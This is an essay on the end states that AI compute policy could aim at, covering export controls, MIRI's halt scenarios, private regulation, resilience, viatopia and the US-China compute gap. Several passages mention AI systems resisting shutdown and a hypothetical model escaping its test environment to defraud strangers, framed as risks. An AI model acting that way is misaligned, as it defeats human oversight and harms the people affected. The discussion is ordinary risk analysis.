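# What AI governance is for in the long run: the end states that compute policy could aim at

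## What is the endgame question, and why is it asked about computing power?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, on which AI systems run. Governments already practise it. They subsidise chip factories, decide which foreign buyers may have the best chips, and have asked companies to report very large computing projects. The endgame question is where these policies should lead, meaning who should hold power over advanced AI in the long run and under what rules.

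The best-known policy of this kind dates from October 2022, when the United States banned the sale of the chips most relevant to AI, and much of the equipment for making them, to Chinese organisations. It has revised the rules several times since, but the official reason has stayed vague. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, complained that officials and lawmakers appeal to "national security" and mostly don't elaborate. That reason is broad enough for people who want opposite futures to support the same rule.

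Some advocates of compute policy want to win an AI race. Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that America "must win the AI race with China". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in May 2026 for tighter chip controls so that democracies would have a "commanding lead" by 2028.

Others want a stronger position in negotiations. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, included extending the American lead to gain time and leverage. The report behind that list, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), also urged the US government to prepare verification measures jointly with China. In a related plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, and hoped that China might eventually take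 part. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, kept export controls in the plan. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, explains the logic: the United States can accept slowing down only if China slows down too, and chip controls would slow China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported a hostile reply to Amodei's plan from China's commerce ministry within days.

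In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an internationally agreed halt to the development of more capable AI and consider an American race for the lead far too dangerous. They still see export controls as useful, because a halt is easier to impose while few actors have the means to break it.

These purposes imply different answers to when the controls should end. A government that wants to win would keep them until nobody could catch up. One that wants to negotiate has to be willing to trade them away for something, such as inspections. A halt would require controls on American chips as well as Chinese ones.

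### End states and transitional arrangements

An end state is the lasting arrangement of power over advanced AI that a policy aims at. A transitional arrangement lasts only until an exit condition is met, such as researchers being able to show that superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) is safe to build.

Export controls look transitional on almost any view. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concluded that they can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Anyone who defends the controls is defending a delay, and should be able to explain what the extra time is for.

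People confuse the two categories partly because a transition can be very long. Barnett and Scher want their halt to last until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe, which they allow could take years, decades or even centuries. A halt that lasts a century is hard to think of as temporary. Yet they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt, and largely defer the question of what comes afterwards. Plans to win the race are similarly incomplete, because it's fairly clear what getting ahead would involve but much less clear what the winner would then do with everyone else.

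A temporary measure may not end on schedule. An authority that takes control of the world's AI chips for the length of an emergency may decline to give them back. Barnett and Scher themselves say that centralised control of compute during a long moratorium carries a major risk of authoritarian rule. The design of a transition can therefore determine the end state even if nobody chose it.

### Why compute is the lever

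Making an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first detailed case that compute is the easiest of these to govern. The nineteen authors recommended no particular policy and disagreed about which policies would be desirable.

Part of their case is how much compute the best systems need. From about 2010, the compute used to train notable AI models doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of some 350 million over thirteen years. The computation that a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from developers spending more. They had reason to, because a model's error on its training task tends to fall as a power of the compute (error ∝ C^−α, where C is compute and α is a small positive number). Each further cut of the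 same proportion therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor, which is expensive but predictable.

The rest of the case concerns four properties of compute. The first is that large amounts of it are detectable. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. A machine with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Data centers of that size need permits and power supplies, and most are visible from above. However, satellite images don't reveal what the chips are computing, and a determined government could put the building underground.

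Compute is also excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. Ideas are harder to control. Anyone can copy a published research paper for free, and in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power can also be quantified in a way that talent can't. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by its performance relative to one H100.

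Finally, the supply chain is highly concentrated. Nvidia, which had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote, designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of contract manufacturing at the most advanced sizes, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. A handful of governments acting together can therefore regulate most of the world's supply of new chips.

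All of this gives some control over the development of frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, but much less over finished models. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy them and run the copy on relatively few chips. The control over development is not permanent either. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain account of work by the institute's own Barnett and Scher, calls the supply chain "brittle" and warns that chip controls will be much less promising if the supply chain expands before they are in place.

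### The basic tools

A FLOP threshold ties a legal duty to the size of a training run. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total for a run is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

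Export controls restrict which foreign buyers may get chips or chipmaking equipment. In November 2026, according to Rhodium Group, the US Commerce Department extended them to cover a gap that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centres.

Licensing would go further by requiring developers to get permission before using a large amount of compute. Critics object that it could shut out new competitors and let established companies capture their regulator.

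Each tool could serve very different end states. Sastry and colleagues listed several things governments could do by changing who gets compute, including shifting AI development between countries, changing its overall pace, and collaborating on a single megaproject. An international register of chips, which they also suggested, would help with any of these.

### Six tests for an end state

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies catastrophic risks from AI. They judge strategies by four outcomes they want to avoid. These are the first four tests below, and the other two are additions to their list.

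1. Loss of control: AI systems pursue goals that conflict with humanity's interests and disempower it, probably causing extinction.
2. Misuse: malicious or reckless people use AI to do enormous harm, for example with a biological weapon.
3. War: great powers fight a catastrophic conflict over AI.
4. Authoritarian lock-in: the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.
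5. Benefits forgone: people go without cures, wealth and knowledge that AI would have brought sooner.
6. Distribution of power: a few countries or companies make the decisions and keep the gains, even if none of them is a dictatorship.

Barnett and Scher list delayed benefits as a drawback of a halt, but they don't rate this drawback alongside the risks. They seem to pass over it too quickly. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, which is a reason to discount the forecast somewhat, but not to leave the harm from waiting out of the comparison.

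The distribution of power needs its own test because a test for lock-in catches only the worst cases. An arrangement could stay well short of tyranny and still give most of the world no say. Sastry and colleagues noted that the countries practising compute governance are few and mostly in the Global North. Wilkins goes further, arguing that the chip controls exist to protect a US-led economic order. Even if Wilkins is wrong, a government outside the leading group might care less about who wins than about whether it has a say.

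### MIRI's map of the options

Barnett and Scher sorted the possible responses to advanced AI into four scenarios. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them. In the "US National Project", the American government takes growing control of domestic developers, races to superintelligence, and uses the advantage to control AI development in the rest of the world. "Light-Touch" is close to the present situation, with companies making most of the decisions. In "Threat of Sabotage", rival states hold one another back by threatening to wreck any project that goes too far, an idea better known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their ratings of the risks are these:

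| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The authors openly prefer one row and call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous". The ratings are their own judgement, reached mainly by reasoning from the description of each scenario.

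A lot depends on alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals that their makers intend. Barnett and Scher think it may take decades. Amodei thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. A reader who agrees with Amodei would lower the high scores in the first column, which would remove much of the argument for a halt.

The low score for war under a halt also seems too optimistic. According to MIRI's own summary, the risk falls if countries build the off switch through international cooperation. But Barnett and Scher also mention that the United States might find it more politically viable to force other countries to halt first, and a low score is hard to justify in that case.

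The map doesn't cover every end state. It has no row for slow development under mutual inspection, which appears as one way Light-Touch might end, with the United States and China gradually raising the capabilities of their systems while each watches the other. A single international project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, appears only as something that might follow a halt. Amodei's pacing, which came sixteen months later, falls somewhere between Light-Touch and a halt. The map also has no row for a lasting multipolar balance, in which several powers have advanced AI and none can dominate the others. Threat of Sabotage differs from such a balance because it works by keeping everyone below the dangerous level.

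Barnett and Scher say that the scenarios are illustrative and that the real outcome will probably combine them. They also expect some scenarios to turn into others. For example, a national project could become a halt if the people running it became alarmed, and a standoff based on sabotage could also become a halt. Several of the rows are therefore better read as stages than as end states.

China is also missing from the map, except as a rival that might overtake the United States, sabotage it or sign an agreement with it. The map has no row for a Chinese national project or for an arrangement that China proposed. This emphasis is understandable, because Barnett and Scher wrote partly for the American national security community.

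## Does AI policy need an end state at all?

Governments have been making AI policy for years without committing to any of the scenarios MIRI describes. Some people think this is negligent, while others think it is sensible because nobody knows enough about advanced AI to plan an end state for it, and because grand plans have often gone badly for the people who had to live under them.

### The case for choosing a target

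*Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, makes a blunt case for having an end state. In it, the blogger Scott Alexander presents a scenario in which the United States and China build superintelligence slowly, under mutual inspection. He complains that most proposals amount to regulating a little more, regulating a little less, or reacting to events as they happen. But a government can't tell whether a rule or a reaction is good unless it knows what it is trying to bring about, and Alexander thinks most people can't even picture AI going well.

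Alexander also cites the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in a crisis and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. If Friedman was right, a government that declines to plan will probably end up with somebody else's plan, chosen in a hurry by frightened people, rather than keeping its options open. Alexander therefore offers the scenario as a "floor" for judging other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centers, or weakening safety rules to compete with China, Alexander thinks voters should ask where the proposal leads and whether that is at least as good as the scenario. Alexander wrote parts of the scenario and so is not a neutral judge of it, but the test would work just as well with a rival plan.

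Without a target, measures can also work against each other. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that export controls keep advanced compute from America's adversaries while domestic safety rules fail to deal with the catastrophic risks of the same capabilities at home. This combination makes some sense if the government mainly aims to win, but very little if it mainly aims to avoid a disaster. The paper attributes the conflict to bad analogies rather than a missing target, since regulators sometimes treat AI as a product and sometimes as infrastructure. It proposes checks and balances spread over many institutions, so it agrees with Alexander about the problem but not the solution.

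Policy can also drift a long way when nobody has decided where it should stop. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, described how this happened to chip export controls. The Biden administration began with a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a narrow range of products. Smuggling and legal workarounds let chips through, and within about two years the administration was writing rules for large data centers and advanced models worldwide. Ball tells the story as a warning about export controls, but it is also a good argument for Alexander's side, because a series of sensible-looking repairs turned a policy that promised narrow restrictions into something close to a worldwide system of compute control.

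### The case against

Ball nevertheless thinks it is a mistake to design the permanent arrangement now. Once the transition to advanced AI has settled down, the world may need a much more expansive regime or a much lighter one, and Ball considers it impossible to predict which. This is partly because AI will change governments too, and nobody can yet describe what they will be able to do.

Even people who want AI policy to have a direction admit they know little about where it would lead. The philosopher William MacAskill told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the common vision of a good society shared with trillions of AI beings is "a void", and said he had "no clue" what such a society would look like. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policy shouldn't rest on probabilities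 of AI catastrophe, because these have nothing like the data behind an insurer's tables. They would make gathering evidence a policy goal in its own right.

A plan for the whole world also creates a danger of abuse, because it needs somebody powerful enough to carry it out, and that power would remain available for other purposes if the plan failed or its makers lost office. Kapoor raises a related worry about "extraordinary interventions", or drastic restrictions on a new technology. In passages quoted in a commentary by Stephen Downes, Kapoor objects that such measures respond to harms that are only anticipated, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. The first objection seems weak when the harm is extinction, because nobody can wait for a demonstration. The other two are harder to dismiss, especially for a regime that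 would have to last decades.

The alternative is to solve problems one at a time. Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar attitude "protopianism". Its advantage is that mistakes stay small enough to notice and reverse. Ball takes a version of it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who distinguished orders built around a goal from orders built around a process. Ball's model of a process is the US Constitution, which sets out how Americans settle disputes but not what they should achieve.

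That comparison narrows the disagreement more than Ball seems to notice. A constitution is a lasting arrangement of power, so it is an end state in the sense that matters for compute policy. Ball's real objection is to fixing outcomes in advance. Someone could share that objection and still want to know who will control the chips in 2050.

### Resilience instead of a final order

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the fullest current case for adapting without a blueprint in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation in November. They call AI a transformative general-purpose technology, and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they doubt that capabilities will determine how fast society changes.

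Kapoor and colleagues explain this with a chart. One axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously the person takes the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives score high on potential and low on bottlenecks, since they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the same is true of some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to keep society safe mainly by slowing the improvement of AI. People with the opposite scores understand the obstacles well but want to defend them, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the less crowded corner where both scores are high.

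Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but faster discovery doesn't shorten the clinical trials that follow, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They see institutions both as a source of stability and as in need of serious reform.

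They apply the same caution to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. They take the possibility seriously. But most tests of it use tasks where a computer can easily check success, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, presumably because findings like this can go out of date within months.

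The bottleneck argument is strongest for AI's benefits. A new drug has to pass through hospitals, regulators and insurers, whereas someone building a biological weapon doesn't seek approval. Organisations also don't always slow adoption, even in critical infrastructure, where one would expect operators to be slow and careful. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) reported in December that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

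Kapoor and colleagues would answer that this is why resilience has to become central. Resilience means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm, instead of relying on nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that nonproliferation is brittle because everything depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience distributes defenses across society. Someone who gets past a chip control faces no further barrier, but if a laboratory that sells synthetic DNA fails to screen an order, there may still be disease surveillance, vaccine capacity and a competent police force.

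Narayanan and Kapoor had sorted the measures into four kinds in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and policy skills that any effective defense requires;
- doing things that help whatever course AI takes;
- taking measures that make sense only if AI remains under human control.

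Resilience is not entirely neutral about the future, because the last kind relies on an assumed answer to the question that worries MIRI most.

The approach is attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone to settle which capabilities are dangerous overall. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of cyber skills, which help both attackers and security companies find weaknesses in software. Nobody can say with confidence which side gains more, so either releasing or restricting a model might turn out to be a mistake, but patching the software helps in both cases.

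The drawback is that resilience needs a great many people to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Resilience depends on improving ordinary policymaking, which is slow and rigid in Washington, and it is politically easier to justify rules for a few AI companies than for society at large. They warn that a government that neglects resilience now will have to take extraordinary measures later that will be more onerous and less effective.

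A deeper objection is that the institutions expected to adapt may themselves stop serving human interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served those interests largely because they needed human participation. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. As machines outcompete people in these roles, institutions need people less and are under less pressure to treat them well. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing politics and culture.

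If this is right, step-by-step adaptation could fail without any single step looking like a failure. Kapoor and colleagues call for institutional reform, but that reform has to come from voters and officials while they still have leverage, and a policy without a target gives them no obvious way to notice when they are losing it.

### Ball's market in regulators

Ball's proposal is more specific about who would govern. Companies that develop frontier AI would accept outside oversight in exchange for protection from certain lawsuits.

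A legislature would first create a commission to license private regulators, which would have to show technical and legal credibility and independence from the industry. Each private regulator would publish safety and security standards. A developer could choose to join one, undergo a yearly audit, and receive a certificate if it met the standards. While certified, it would have a safe harbor from tort liability (the ordinary duty to compensate people for wrongful injury) when a customer misused its model to harm someone.

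The protection would disappear if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would not cover civil rights or consumer law, or a developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped from a company's test environment and began defrauding strangers, the company could still be sued. Ball is also open to a weaker version in which full protection applies only below some level of damage, such as $500 million. Above that, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims could show otherwise.

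Ball defends the bargain by comparing AI to telephones and electricity. Nobody can sue the phone company over a fraudster's calls, and intelligence has even more uses than a phone line. Without a safe harbor, Ball expects judges and juries with no expertise to write the first real standards for AI, one odd case at a time. Ball also argues that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back months in its competition with China. Ball presents the scheme as pure process, but this last argument shows that part of its purpose is to keep American companies moving quickly.

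Developers could flock to the most lenient regulator. Ball proposes to deter this through collective punishment. If the commission finds that a private regulator has been negligent, it can revoke the regulator's license, and every company under that regulator loses its protection from lawsuits. Careful companies would therefore avoid sharing a regulator with careless ones. But the threat might not be credible. If most of the leading developers had joined the same regulator, revoking its license would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and a government that wanted to stay ahead of China would be tempted not to do it.

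Compute plays only a small part in Ball's approach. Ball accepts that chips are easier to control than software but thinks they are the wrong tool for governing AI domestically. Chips that checked what their owners were computing would amount to a legally required security hole, and perhaps a back door for government surveillance. They might also drive users to an underground market. Ball thinks it is more useful to regulate the company, because thresholds based on models become outdated so quickly.

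Ball has several reasons for putting domestic institutions before international ones. In April 2025, when Ball was writing, the United States and China disagreed on many issues, including technical standards, and there was no path to a global regime even if AI might one day require it. Ball also believes that countries have a right to decide how to use AI, short of truly catastrophic harm, and doubts that anyone could enforce even that limit without watching every use of AI on Earth. An opportunity for international cooperation may also be brief, and the United States is more likely to seize it if it already has working practices to export. Private regulators can also operate across borders more easily than governments can. This is close to Friedman's advice about crises, except that Ball would have an institution ready, rather than a plan like Alexander's.

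### Aiming for a good position

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia" (roughly, "by way of this place") rather than following a blueprint or a purely piecemeal approach. Viatopia is a halfway stage at which society is already heading for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Lost hikers can similarly see the point of climbing to higher ground before they know where they should end up.

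The argument against aiming for a utopia is that every generation has produced confident pictures of the perfect society that later generations found appalling, and there's no reason to think ours would do better. The argument against solving problems piecemeal instead is that the transition to superintelligence will bring many enormous problems at once, and somebody has to rank them. For example, governments may have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. Fixing the most urgent problem first doesn't settle that choice, and it may favor quick gains over humanity's long-term prospects.

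MacAskill adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to describe what a good position consists of. Rawls's "primary goods" are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might have primary goods too, and MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to coordinate to avoid war. In his view, society should also keep a wide variety of futures possible and make decisions in ways that let better arguments win over time.

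One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had promoted earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from calamity and then take its time to debate what the best future would be. MIRI's long moratorium would also make the world wait, but its purpose is to allow time to learn how to build AI safely. A long reflection would continue even after somebody had worked that out.

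One reader of the essay asked for examples where viatopianism and protopianism would recommend different actions, since protopians, who fix problems one by one, also care about health, wealth and peace. The same reader suggested that competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects and strong antitrust law, might already be the best route. Another replied that efficient markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which is compatible with billions of people living in poverty. Reaching a really good outcome might also require massive redistribution. So even people who like the idea of viatopia could disagree about its economics for a long time.

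For compute policy, the idea is more useful for rejecting options than for choosing among the rest. It counts against an authority that could control the world's chips permanently, because that closes off possible futures, and against a reckless race, because that risks ending them. It helps much less with choosing between, for example, a ten-year halt and ten years of careful development. MacAskill's list also contains a tension, because it includes structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Somebody would have to decide when those structures were good enough to protect, and from then on they would look a lot like an end state.

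### Does a light touch leave the race running?

MIRI thinks the most likely danger is that developers lose control of what they build, and it objects that a light touch does nothing to prevent this. Companies would keep competing to make more capable systems, and some would release them openly. Some advocates of a light touch hope that defensive technology will keep up, but MIRI thinks it won't, because biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against. MIRI also expects a light touch to be unstable, because governments will step in as AI becomes more important to their armies and economies.

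A defender of resilience can reply that winning the AI race matters less than the competitors believe. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has the atomic bomb or doesn't, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees, like that of electricity, so coming second need not mean defeat. Jackson, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, adds that countries able to cope with recurring AI accidents could outperform those that took the early lead. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to cut corners.

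This is a good reply to the fear of losing to a rival, but it does much less to address loss of control, because a company doesn't need a geopolitical motive to build something dangerous. MIRI makes this point about its own sabotage scenario, where countries that had stopped competing for strategic advantage might still build risky systems for the money. On loss of control, the reply relies on the claim that bottlenecks will slow AI's effects enough for people to notice trouble and correct it. That may well be true of systems that people can still switch off, but MIRI is worried about systems that would try to prevent people from doing so, and better hospitals and power grids would do little to stop those.

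Ball's scheme fares somewhat better, since private regulators could require research on alignment and control, which Ball lists among the safeguards that only frontier developers can provide. But the scheme is voluntary and makes no one responsible for deciding that a system is too dangerous to build, so the race would continue, though among better-audited companies. The main reward for taking part is protection from lawsuits over misuse by customers. Companies would remain liable for a model that escaped, which gives them some incentive to be careful, but liability is not much use if the escape is so catastrophic that no courts remain to enforce it.

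Viatopia avoids the objection in theory, because a world with very low catastrophic risk can't contain an uncontrolled race, but MacAskill doesn't say in his essay how to stop one. MIRI's off switch seems like a natural way to do it. MIRI argues that countries could build the switch before they agree that a halt is necessary, and someone who wants to keep many futures open should want the option to stop. Kapoor and Ball would both have reason to be suspicious. The switch would depend heavily on control of compute, the single chokepoint that Kapoor and Narayanan call brittle, and it could require the chip monitoring that Ball regards as a back door. It would also give the option to stop mainly to whoever controlled it.

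## Could one country or alliance settle the matter by staying ahead?

People who want a lasting lead doubt that anyone can spread control of advanced AI evenly, so they want the United States, or an alliance of democracies around it, to have the most control.

### From chips to a lead

The plan begins with denying rivals advanced chips. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 graphics processors, and a training run could take millions by 2030.

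A developer with more compute can train better models and run more experiments, which is how researchers find better algorithms. Recursive self-improvement would need compute too, so a developer that is ahead may get further ahead.

The leader could then use its lead to set terms, for example by trading access to chips for inspections. The rival might agree because its position is getting worse. This would end in a negotiated settlement, for which the leader would probably have to give up some of its advantage.

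A country or alliance that is well ahead could instead slow down to make time for safety work without being overtaken at once. Its lead would shrink as it did so, so this is a transitional arrangement, and it leaves open what happens when the rival catches up.

A country or alliance could also use its lead to dominate, by making its rivals' weapons useless or stopping anyone else from building comparable AI systems. The result would be close to a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

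A government can't fully pursue all three, because it can't bargain with a lead it has already used up on caution. Beijing can't tell from the chip controls which use Washington intends. Even a sincere American promise to use the lead only for safety would be hard to believe, since the next president could break it.

### Where the idea came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the idea famous in June 2024 with a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, with superintelligence soon after, which he thought would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. All three uses appear in the essays, which argue that the free world had to win, that a lead of two years instead of two months could matter greatly for safety, and that Washington could offer China a deal once an American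 victory was clear.

Aschenbrenner also expected a US national project, which the essays call "The Project". By 2027 or 2028, the government would take charge of the leading laboratories' work, in a relationship much like the one it has with defense contractors. Aschenbrenner argued that startups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and preferred that a military chain of command, checked by the courts and Congress, control superintelligence rather than a few chief executives. MIRI describes a very similar scenario, "US National Project", but considers it a disaster.

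Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, proposed that a coalition of democracies, rather than a single country, take the lead. The coalition would secure its own chip supply, delay its adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing. Amodei acknowledged that the advantage might be only temporary, but hoped the democracies could make it durable, an outcome he called an "eternal 1991".

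By December 2025 the argument had become more about practical measures and less about the long-run outcome. Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor the United States could control, and recommended strict limits on both. Chhabra considered the tools the more durable source of leverage, because a country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips but finds it very hard to reproduce a whole set of tools.

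Chhabra testified that the main question for American policy was how to keep China behind "for as long as possible". He gave no condition there for ending the controls. He hoped that an American victory would build democratic values into the infrastructure of the AI era, but this could mean either an international agreement or permanent American supremacy.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

The most detailed recent case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived.

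In the scenario Anthropic wants, the US government has closed the main loopholes in its chip controls, so smuggling chips into China is hard and Chinese companies can no longer rent controlled chips in foreign data centers. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so when an American lab makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI. Countries want to join the winning coalition, which strengthens it, and the United States gains leverage over China on AI governance and trade.

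In the other scenario, the loopholes stay open or get wider. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get deeper into other countries' infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the Global South. They use older Chinese chips, which they can spare because American chips help supply the Chinese market.

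Anthropic says it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if governments act, and puts the current lead at "at least several months". It rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects an "ongoing contest for advantage". This is more realistic than expecting a single moment of victory, but it means that the favorable scenario is not an end state, since it describes who is ahead in one particular year and the contest continues afterwards.

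Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits from rules that hold them back. But in September 2025 it also stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which presumably cost it money. The timing was political too. Anthropic published during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* was harsher, comparing the company's writing on China to religious dogma and describing the company as unwilling to consider contradictory evidence.

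### The gap in compute

There is good evidence that America has a large lead in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure by modeling Huawei's supplies. It estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the totals are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, Huawei's share is only 6%.

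These estimates don't support everything advocates of controls have said. Chhabra told the Senate that American-designed chips probably outnumbered Chinese ones by about a hundred to one. By Epoch's count, Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and Huawei made 800,000, a ratio of less than six to one. The gap in total computing power is much larger, mostly because of the quality of the chips.

Individual data centers show the same thing. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images and used the amount of heat the units could remove to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They then estimated which chips Huawei had available to fill the buildings. They put the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents,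 about 7% of that of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000, so the share could be about 3% to 12%.

The difference in electricity is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power available to the site's computers at 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives about 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. Horinger has 18% of the power but only 7% of the compute because its chips do less computation per watt. China can partly compensate with electricity, where it is strongest. Chhabra testified that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added.

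Horinger, one of the biggest AI sites in China, is about two years behind the biggest in the world. It reached 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. In August 2024, the largest in Epoch AI's list of record-holding data centers was a Google site of that size.

### Why Chinese models are much closer

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in compute, which is about two years, so compute does not translate directly into capability. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a similar result for a newer model from CAISI, the US government's testing center. For hacking skills the gap may be shrinking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, relayed a finding by Britain's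 AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models, which were Chinese and whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

Some people think the gap has closed altogether. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the leading American models in tests of front-end coding. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, put the difference between the two countries' top models at 2.7%.

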